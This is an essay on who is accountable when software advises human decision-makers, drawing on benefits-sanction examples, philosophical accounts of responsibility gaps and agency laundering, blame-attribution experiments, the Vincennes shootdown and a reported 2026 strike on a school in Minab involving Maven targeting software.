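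The difference in questioning is smaller than it used to be, because a language model can answer the officer's question about the telephone call. It may be wrong about how it reached its first answer, but people often make the same mistake, as the shoppers with the stockings did. We trust blood tests without questioning them because someone has checked them against samples whose contents were known. Zeiser thinks learning systems are harder to trust than scientific findings, because their designers often rely on intuition rather than established methods. Even so, a department could test a system's factual predictions against what later happened.

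The comparison with experts therefore works fairly well for facts but fails for the meaning of "good cause". Suppose a senior colleague tells the officer that caring for a relative never counts as good cause, and the officer imposes the sanction without any reason of his own. "My colleague said so" would be a poor answer to the claimant, however experienced the colleague was. If deferring to a human on this question doesn't excuse the officer from making the judgement himself, the comparison doesn't excuse deferring to a machine either.

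### Many people responsible at once

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the problem with AI is too much responsibility, not too little. On this view, people are answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. The main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. By contrast, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase hidden behind it owes no such account, because people have no general duty to guard against breaking hidden vases.

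When an AI system does harm, many people meet Kiener's condition, including the system's developers, testers, regulators and users. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in holding that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", so each of them can be fully responsible. If a developer's software speeds the car up whenever fog seems to clear, and the car's owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet, both must answer for the resulting crash. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer but does not remove it. Someone who only stood ready to cause the harm is not answerable for it, so a manager who would have imposed the sanction if the officer had refused does not have to answer for it, but the officer still does.

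Kiener argues that it isn't feasible to question everyone and would be arbitrary to pick out a few. One solution is for people to volunteer, so that others can fairly hold them responsible. Lang and her co-authors similarly propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and the companies that employ them should jointly take on responsibility. Before switching the software on, a benefits department could decide who would answer for the data, the recommendation and the final decision.

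However, Kiener's answerability requires less than the claimant wants. The lorry driver can give a sufficient answer by saying "I did my best, but I failed". The supplier, the director and the officer could each give the claimant an honest account of their own part, but it might be that none of them could say why looking after her father did not count as good cause.

Critics may also say that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that once there is a fair way of making people answer, it is unclear what blame would add, unless the answers reveal a fault. In an office where people sign files they haven't read, the answers would often reveal a fault and lead to blame.

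### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven want designers to prevent responsibility gaps by keeping systems under meaningful human control. Zeiser summarises their two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved to understand the system well enough and be willing to take responsibility for what it does.

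The benefits software fails the tracking condition if it recommends more sanctions on Fridays, or if its recommendation would be the same whether the father had broken a hip or lost his glasses. The department fails the tracing condition if nobody there understands how the software behaves. A department could usefully apply both tests before buying any software.

Herman Veluwenkamp objects that the tracking condition is ambiguous. The relevant reasons might be those that actually move a particular person, or those that count regardless of what anyone thinks. People disagree about the second kind in unsettled cases, so a designer has to decide whose view the system should follow. Passing both tests also doesn't make the decision the officer's own. The software could follow the department's idea of a good excuse, and the director could understand the software thoroughly and accept responsibility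 for it, while the officer who signs doesn't know what it treats as a good excuse or why.

### Agency laundering

An institution may also prefer that nobody can trace a decision back to it. According to Rubel and colleagues, an institution launders its agency if:

1. it is morally responsible for some area of decisions;
2. it gives a tool, a process or another person a part in causing them;
3. it presents that tool, process or person as neutral, reliable or the like;
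4. this obscures how far the institution itself causes the results; and
5. it therefore fails to account for them properly.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Suppose the university head who wanted to abolish a subject had appointed the committee because they sincerely believed in democratic decisions, not to avoid blame. The head would then have to account only for appointing it, and colleagues could openly ask about that choice, even if the result was easy to guess.

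Rubel, Castro and Pham's clearest public example is the school district in Houston, Texas, which used a statistical model called EVAAS in decisions to dismiss teachers. The district defended the model as a reliable measure of students' progress. But students can make little progress for reasons unrelated to their teacher, and the American Statistical Association said in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores such models use. A dismissed teacher who asked why got an answer about students' progress rather than about their own teaching. Checking a single score was also impractical because it meant recalculating all of them.

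Rubel and colleagues contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, who was sentenced by a Wisconsin judge who had seen his COMPAS score. The judge also gave other reasons for the sentence, and the state's supreme court ruled that such a score must always have independent support. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the courts did not launder their agency, but they admit that the judge may have found the other reasons afterwards. That possibility considerably weakens the requirement for independent support. The federal judges who decided the general's appeal also gave respectable legal reasons, which may have left out what influenced their decision.

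Talk of responsibility gaps can help an institution obscure its own responsibility, which is known as agency laundering. For example, a supplier that says nobody could have predicted what its software would learn draws attention away from its decision to sell software it couldn't predict. An institution can also shift responsibility onto an employee by giving them the formal power to decide and then pointing to their signature.

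### Four versions of the sanction

Suppose the regulations permit a sanction that is too harsh, since the claimant did what most decent people would have done. The software recommends the sanction and the officer approves it. Who has to answer for it depends on what information the software gave him and what he was able to do.

| Version | Who is accountable | Who can give the reasons | Whose values decided |
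|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given and checked | The officer | The officer | The officer's |
| Reasons given and ignored | The officer, and managers who tolerate it | Nobody as their own, though the software's are on record | Those built into the software |
| No reasons available | The department, and the officer if he had grounds to refuse | Nobody | Unknown, probably those of earlier officers |
| No time or authority to refuse | The managers | The managers, for the arrangement only | The department's |

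In the first version, the software reports that nobody has confirmed the fall and that the claimant rang two days late. The officer telephones the neighbour, who confirms the fall. He thinks about the delay, decides that people with a good excuse should still report it the same day, and imposes the sanction because the claimant did not. The reason came from the software, but he has examined and accepted it, and the claimant can challenge him on it. If his view was reasonable, she may think he chose badly without blaming him much.

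The second officer has the same explanation on his screen but doesn't read it. The software lists the fall as unconfirmed, although the neighbour's statement is in the file. He could have found the mistake in a minute, so he has little excuse. He can read the explanation to the claimant when she complains, but it doesn't give his reasons, because he only wanted to finish. The sanction is therefore evidence of his carelessness, not of his opinion of people who look after their parents. His managers share the blame if they do nothing despite knowing that officers sign without reading.

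The third officer reads everything and is inclined to excuse the claimant, but gives way to an unexplained recommendation. Baum and colleagues' argument would largely excuse him, since he couldn't tell whether he or the software was right. That is fair if he had grounds to think the software had relevant information that he lacked, as when the department has told him that it checks ambulance records. It is less fair if the only open question was what counts as good cause, because he could give reasons for excusing her but none for sanctioning her. He can explain why he deferred to the software, and the director can explain why she bought it, but neither can explain why the claimant was sanctioned. In either case, the department is accountable for giving him advice that he couldn't examine.

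The fourth officer has ninety seconds for each file, and his managers discipline anyone who rejects more than a few recommendations. Rubel and colleagues discuss Ben Wagner's view that people in this position have responsibility but little agency. They also discuss Madeleine Elish, who calls such people a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash, because they absorb blame that belongs to the system around them. The managers are accountable for the claimant's sanction. They can explain the time limit, but nobody can explain what was wrong with her excuse, because nobody considered her case.

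However, the fourth officer's lack of control is a matter of degree. The staff in Allegheny County sometimes rejected the tool's recommendations even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so an obstacle of this kind is not a complete excuse. If the officer can refuse a few recommendations each week, he is accountable for whether he saves those refusals for the claimants who need them most. He may also have a duty to tell someone that he cannot do the job properly. And if the letter says that an officer has carefully considered the claimant's circumstances, he can be blamed for signing a statement he knows is false.

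The claimant would receive the same letter in all four versions, and the only name on it would be the officer's. Unless the department records what the officer saw, how long he spent and whether he could have refused, she will have to guess whom to blame.

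## Do people blame the advised person less?

Psychologists have studied whom people blame when an advised decision goes wrong. Their experiments measure perceived responsibility, which is how responsible people say someone is, and this may differ from how responsible that person actually is. If most people would blame an officer who had no real chance to refuse, they could be wrong. People's opinions still matter because they affect whom claimants complain about, what juries decide and perhaps how carefully officials work.

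An officer who follows software's advice might get less blame than one who decides alone, one who follows a colleague's advice, or one who overrules the software. Different experiments make different comparisons, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

### How advised people see themselves

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. In the last video every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility.

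Participants left with one action felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, so having some choice seems to matter more than having a lot of it. A benefits officer who can either sanction or excuse a claimant has two options, which might be enough to feel responsible. But the drone system removed options without recommending any of those left, so the experiment doesn't show how responsible people feel when they freely choose against a machine's advice.

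People with one action could still reject it, but participants across all groups rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. An officer whose managers punish refusals is in a similar position. Limiting people to one action was the only restriction that made them feel less responsible. It was also the only one that improved decisions in the first nine videos; people with two or four actions did no better than those with six. It is unclear whether people with one action blamed the AI instead. The paper's abstract reports that ratings of the AI stayed the same across groups, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

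Clinicians tend to say that responsibility stays with them. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study of cancer care, one participant said of a wrong reading that "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI". Physicians interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* agreed, but complained that they answer for tools whose design they don't control. Interviews like these may show what clinicians think they ought to say more than how they would feel after a mistake.

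People may also assign less responsibility to a machine than to a human colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read that a bank employee had processed loans with either an AI system or another employee, and that an audit had found the team at fault for a mistake such as discriminating against applicants. They then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants who imagined being the employee assigned themselves 7 to 10 points more when their partner was an AI. Observers judging somebody else also assigned the human 9 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human partner, which explained part of the difference.

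Nobody in these experiments worked alone, so the results don't show whether working with an AI makes people feel more responsible than working alone. The scale also divided all responsibility between the employee and the partner, so participants could not blame the bank. In the first experiment, people paired with an AI rated their own share at 48 out of 100, which left slightly more than half to the AI.

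### How observers see them

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults about a fictional legal decision that had gone wrong because somebody or something gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each participant read one of three versions and rated the human reviewer and the AI system on a scale from 1 to 7:

| The AI's part in the decision | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
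|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation that the human could examine and reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis while the human mainly checked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The officer's situation is closest to the second row, where the reviewer could reject the advice and was still rated over a point less responsible than in the first. The versions also differed in what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how easily the human could intervene, so the drop can't be attributed to advice alone. Participants may have excused the third reviewer because the job was narrow, not because a machine was involved, and they might have excused someone who rubber-stamped a colleague's analysis just as much. The ratings combined blame with legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors, so they don't show how much blame alone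 fell. All the participants were aged 18 to 35 and lived in one city.

Whether the adviser is a human or an AI seems to matter little. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to act selfishly. They shifted slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers (an average score of 37.8 against 35.7), but they did not punish the decision-maker any less for following a human. Nyilasy and colleagues found a much larger difference in the same direction, perhaps because they studied teammates, who share the work, while an adviser only comments on it.

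*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes an older experiment in which 200 people saw real bail cases from Florida, presented as if a judge had followed advice from either an AI program or another judge. Participants blamed both advisers to a similar degree and wanted both to justify their advice, though they wanted this slightly more from the human. They were less willing to say that the AI had the task of protecting defendants' rights or preventing crime, or that it had the skills to do so. The researchers did not ask about the judge who took the advice. If blaming an adviser leaves less blame for the judge, the result suggests that an AI relieves a judge of about as much blame as a colleague does, but people may blame both the adviser and the judge in full.

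### Doctors who reject the advice

In American malpractice trials, juries often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults as mock jurors for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. The jurors read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, and the doctor either followed this advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, and the jurors rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

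Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The average ratings can be arranged by the treatment the patient received:

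| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Higher dose, AI agreed | Higher dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023–24 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, jurors rated the same treatment 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI agreed with it, whichever dose the doctor gave. They were therefore more lenient towards doctors who followed bad advice than towards doctors who overruled good advice, although the patient was harmed in both cases. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern held up. It did among Americans, but the benefit of the AI's agreement had shrunk to 0.42 points. The two samples may differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that an AI's agreement now protects doctors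 less from blame.

These experiments didn't include a doctor working without AI, so they can't show whether AI advice protects doctors or only makes rejecting it riskier. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises a study of more than 1,300 people by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that included this comparison. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When no AI was involved, just over 56% of the mock jurors sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% did, a drop that could be due to chance. When the AI had found it, nearly 75% did.

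So agreement from the AI helped the radiologist only a little, while disagreement hurt a lot. Jurors were more forgiving when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. Only a third sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors knew what proportion of the scans it cleared were abnormal. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI gets everything right unless they are told its error rate.

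The same group then tested whether the way a radiologist works with the AI affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, which the group published in March 2026. The AI flagged a scan as abnormal, and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Of the 282 participants, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when he or she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The independent first opinion may have made the difference, or the extra reading alone may have. Either way, recording a provisional decision before seeing the software's recommendation might also protect officers from blame.

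Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that the consequences of disagreeing with AI encourage radiologists to go along with it, and that patients end up paying for unnecessary tests and follow-up. This resembles the suggestion that judges in Virginia used low risk scores to protect themselves from political criticism. The benefits officer may have less to fear from disagreeing, though, since no later scan can prove him wrong about "good cause". His risk depends more on whether his managers treat the software's recommendation as the correct answer.

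### The nearest human

A different worry is that people blame the human too much, as in the moral crumple zones mentioned earlier. Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human.

One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which turned a minor fault into a partial meltdown. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but engineers had designed a misleading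 control room, and managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out, the automated system had also failed to recognise her. The driver was supervising a machine that acted by itself. An officer who has time to read the file and is free to reject a system's advice has much more control, so it may be fair to blame him for the decision. Blame is harder to justify when he has ninety seconds for a file and gets into trouble for rejecting the advice.

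Liu and Li's results seem to count against Elish, because observers held the human less responsible as the machine took over. If they had just blamed the nearest person, the rating would have stayed at 5.56. But the reviewer who mainly checked for procedural errors was still rated 3.87, close to the middle of the scale. That could be too much responsibility or about the right amount. The experiment can't show which, because it measures only how much responsibility people assign, not how much the reviewer deserves.

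*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports stronger evidence against the idea. In its first experiment, 50 participants rated the AI's blame for a bad outcome at 78 on average and its user's at 45. The researchers suggest that participants may have blamed the AI more because it was closer to the outcome in time, or because it had broken a moral norm while the user had done nothing wrong. This result is weaker evidence about automated advisors than about machines that act, because with an advisor the order is reversed. The software recommends a sanction and the officer then imposes it.

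Experiments of this kind also leave out much of what Elish describes. Participants usually read a short, accurate account of what the human and the machine each did. After Three Mile Island, the public heard about the operators' mistakes first and about the control room's design later, often at the end of an article. The claimant, who has only a signed letter, is more like those newspaper readers than the participants.

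### When the machine cannot take the blame

Experiments often let people blame the AI, but a court normally cannot find a machine at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives the AI's share of the blame when the AI cannot be held at fault. Their 199 mock jurors read about accidents involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that provided the system, the user and the AI. They were then told that an AI is not a legal person, and divided the fault again without it.

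About 36% of the jurors had blamed the AI at least once. Three of them gave the same first answer about a leaked manuscript, but reacted differently when they could no longer blame the machine:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
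| Third juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror treated the AI's fault as the company's. The second divided it in proportion to the blame each party already had. The third gave all of it to the victim and the user, along with some of the company's own share. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the company did not take on all of the AI's share. But Nguyen and colleagues also found that the company received less than a proportional division would have given it in only 26 of 95 answers. In 16 of those, the user took some of the difference.

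This suggests how a moral crumple zone could form even if people are quite willing to blame machines. They might blame the software when they first hear about a case, then move some of that blame to a person once a complaint form or a court leaves the software out. But the evidence is limited. Every juror had to answer twice, and no group reconsidered its answers with the AI still included, so some jurors may just have changed their minds. Also, the users in these stories gave instructions to an AI, whereas the benefits officer receives advice from one.

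### Telling doctors who is responsible

Perceived responsibility could also matter because people who expect to answer for a decision may take more care over it. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether different ways of assigning responsibility change how well doctors diagnose. They had 96 licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups, diagnose ten written cases. After giving a first diagnosis, the physicians saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and could change their answer.

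One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group received no such instructions.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
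| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, perhaps because they already assumed, like the clinicians in the interviews, that mistakes would be their responsibility. Physicians who shared responsibility equally were much worse at judging how likely they were to be right. They also seemed less accurate, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. The dynamic group did clearly better than all the others.

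The equal and dynamic groups both changed their diagnoses to follow the AI more often than the control group did. The dynamic group ended up much more accurate than the equal group, so it was probably better at recognising good advice. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made the equal group less careful, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The timing of the reminders may also have helped the dynamic group more than their message about responsibility did. A message such as "You and the AI disagree, so check again" might have worked just as well. Either message could lose its effect once doctors have seen it hundreds of times.

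The cases came from a medical licensing exam, so they put no patients at risk and had known answers, unlike disputes about "good cause". A department could show its officers a similar reminder whenever they disagreed with the software. They might then notice a neighbour's statement they had overlooked, but they might also take the reminder as a hint to accept the software's answer.

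## Who answers when targeting software advises a commander?

Military commanders have relied on automated advisors for decades, and nobody can reverse their mistakes the way a tribunal can reverse a sanction. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's systems detected and labelled nearby aircraft, but the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

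*Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (Hew, 2017) describes how the display helped to mislead the crew. The airliner took off at 10.17 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. It answered the ship's identification query with a code that generally means a civilian flight. At 10.20 a code that Iranian military aircraft regularly used appeared beside the airliner's symbol on the display, and the crew classified the airliner as military. The ship's equipment was probably still pointing at the airport and had picked up a different aircraft there, although no official has confirmed this.

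The crew also confused two aircraft because a track number had been reassigned. The *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner 4474, but a frigate nearby was tracking it as 4131, and the merged record kept the frigate's number. The label 4474 then passed to an aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. At 10.22 Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" At least one crew member seems to have typed in that number and found an aircraft that was descending and speeding up. The crew apparently came to believe that the airliner, which they had not identified, was descending towards them, when it was climbing.

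Hew, a researcher at Australia's defence science agency, draws a general conclusion about commanders:

1. A moral agent must think about what information means and be able to find out whether it is true.
2. A command system can lead commanders to process symbols by rule without thinking about what they stand for, or leave them no way to check the symbols.
3. Therefore a command system can take away a commander's moral agency.

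The first half of step 2 comes from John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese receives cards with Chinese symbols and uses a rulebook to choose which cards to send back. His replies may be perfect even though he understands none of them. Hew thinks a commander who fires whenever a symbol crosses a line on a screen is in the same position.

But the man in the room still has a mind and knows he is following a rulebook. A commander who works by rote likewise knows that firing kills people, and may be to blame for agreeing to work that way. Working by rote doesn't describe Rogers well either, since he wanted to know what the aircraft was doing. Hew first suspected that the ship's design made the commander process symbols mindlessly, but settled on the narrower claim that meaning was lost at particular moments, such as when someone typed in four digits.

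The requirement that commanders be able to check their information is more useful, although "moral agency" seems the wrong name for what they lose when they can't. Someone misled by a faulty display for a few minutes is still a moral agent, but may have an excuse. Hew accepts that commanders who could have checked and chose not to are accountable for their ignorance. If they could not check, responsibility might pass to the people who designed or authorised the system, but Hew knows of no established procedure for dividing it among them.

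### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported a week later that the school stood at the edge of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Two missiles hit the school itself, according to a report by UN investigators quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. The investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts go as high as 175.

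There is little doubt that the United States fired the missile. Weapons specialists identified it as a Tomahawk, which only the United States used in that war. President Trump initially tried to blame Iran, but Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* describes a *New York Times* report of 11 March that US military investigators were likely to blame outdated targeting data. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) treats this as a concession, but it is not an official acceptance of responsibility.

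The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts, published its findings on 17 September. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The experts also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the missiles had not missed the compound. The planners may have thought the building was military, so this finding doesn't mean that anyone meant to kill children.

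The mission's evidence is much better on where the missiles landed than on what American officers believed. The mission relied on witnesses, satellite images, videos and documents, and its chair, Sara Hossain, said it had no access to Iran, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The White House accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* carries both responses but quotes no other explanation of the strike from either.

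### What Maven did

Most of the dispute about AI concerns the Maven Smart System, the software the US military uses to plan strikes. Google originally designed Maven to help analysts search huge quantities of video, but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir took over. According to Defense One (2026), Anthropic's chatbot Claude is one part of the system. Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen. It can also suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose munitions, which makes it an automated advisor.

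On 18 March, Albergotti reported for the news site Semafor that AI was not at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg's September account of an unreleased Pentagon review was less favourable to the software. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) and Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarise the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds what Bloomberg reported about Maven's recommendation.

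| | Albergotti, March | Bloomberg, September |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Officials involved in the review |
| How the site became a target | Probably from a list built up over decades | Maven recommended it |
| What went wrong | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Old intelligence and images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI |
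| The software's part | AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake | Staff relied on it for work that used to take analysts hours |

Albergotti's sources mostly described how the military normally selects fixed targets and inferred what had probably happened at Minab. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence, but they are also unnamed, and nobody outside the government can check their account against the review.

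The accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because old information is at fault in both. An analyst can fail to record that a building has become a school, and others can then trust software that repeats the outdated record. Relying too much on software is also a human failing, so Erfan's "Pentagon Blames AI" overstates AI's role in a finding that includes staff cuts and old photographs.

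They do seem to disagree about whether Maven proposed the site, but both could be right, since software can recommend a site from a list that people compiled. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that combines the two explanations. According to the assessment, intelligence maps failed to show that the military had stopped using the building long ago, and the building ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But the article also calls AI's role unclear and quotes officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

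If Maven did recommend the site, staff may have treated the recommendation as new evidence that the site was military, although the recommendation only repeated the old record. The *Vincennes* crew similarly saw two signals side by side and assumed they were about the same aircraft. The staff's mistake would be automation bias only if they also had evidence that the building was a school. Otherwise the better criticism is that nobody looked for such evidence.

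### How much checking is enough?

The law was clear that a working school is not a lawful target unless it has a military use. Military experts told Albergotti that Central Command would have taken the site off its list if anyone had identified it as a school. Unlike the unsettled benefits claim, this case involved doubt that a better record would have removed.

The rules are less specific about how thoroughly planners must check a target. According to Lawfare, customary law binding on the United States requires its forces to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is lawful. This doesn't specify whether planners with hundreds of targets must obtain a new satellite image of each one, or delay an attack until they have it. Someone has to make a value judgement about how much delay and effort to accept to reduce the danger to civilians. At Minab, the most important decision may therefore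 have been how much to check each target, made long before anyone approved the strike, though perhaps nobody made that decision if Maven's speed set the standard.

"Everything feasible" is vague, but it surely includes an internet search. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and satellite images showed that it had new walls and its own entrance. An organisation that can automate such searches has a poor excuse for missing the school, even if it was one site among a great many and is easy to find only now that everyone knows to look for it. Those circumstances would be a fair excuse for a single tired reviewer. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said that the investigators' preliminary findings "cannot be boiled down to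 a blameless mistake", which seems right as a judgement of the organisation.

### Who could have known

The analysts who kept the target data were best placed to know that the building had changed. They could have updated the record, or at least marked it as old, but they depended on a database that the Defense Intelligence Agency was late in replacing. The Decoder also reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If the note was in the military's own files, an analyst may have done the job properly and the organisation lost track of the note, in which case blaming the analysts as a group would wrongly include that person.

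Senior officials controlled both staffing and the speed of the software, and they could have known that checks were becoming less thorough. GZERO Media (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. If 50 people were on duty at all hours to check them, they would have 72 minutes per target at the old rate but about 14 at the new one. Keeping the 72 minutes would require 250 people on duty. Not every target that Maven processes leads to an attack, so these figures don't show how long anyone spent on the school, but they illustrate why staff cuts matter so much when software gets faster.

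Pentagon leaders continued to back Maven after the strike. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) described on 21 March a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg promised Maven stable funding as part of a plan to speed up AI-enabled decisions. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help, because a machine can compare old and new images of every site without getting tired. But a check that relies on the same outdated database would repeat its errors.

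The commander who approved the strike probably knew less about the building than the analysts did, but had the power to stop the strike and could have asked when someone had last examined the site. Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack and refer anything odd for closer examination, but the sources did not know whether anyone had requested one for this building. Rogers had minutes, and believed an aircraft might be about to attack his ship. A fixed building allowed more time, even if commanders wanted to hit many sites before Iran could respond.

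It would still be unfair to expect a commander to search business listings personally. Commanders have to rely on analysts, and this one's file may have shown no sign of a problem. The commander is more to blame if the file showed the date of an old image, or if everybody at headquarters knew that reviewers had stopped checking properly. Amnesty International (2026) says that failing to identify the school would indicate gross negligence, while knowing about it and not taking precautions, such as striking at night, would be reckless. The public evidence fits negligence better, but it doesn't show what the commander saw.

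Palantir could not have corrected the military's records or told Central Command how many targets to approve. But it could have foreseen that some records would be out of date, and designed Maven to show the age of each image or leave unranked any site that nobody had examined recently. Perhaps Maven did this and staff ignored it. Either way, a developer cannot use Matthias's excuse that nobody could predict what a learning machine would do, because bad recommendations from old data are a predictable fault in such software. Anthropic is further removed, and nobody has publicly established what part, if any, Claude played in selecting this target.

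The state could have changed more than any of these people, because it funded the database, bought the software, cut the staff and chose the day of the attack. It is also the only party that can now explain how these decisions combined. But in July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were still asking for the Pentagon's findings. The military had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

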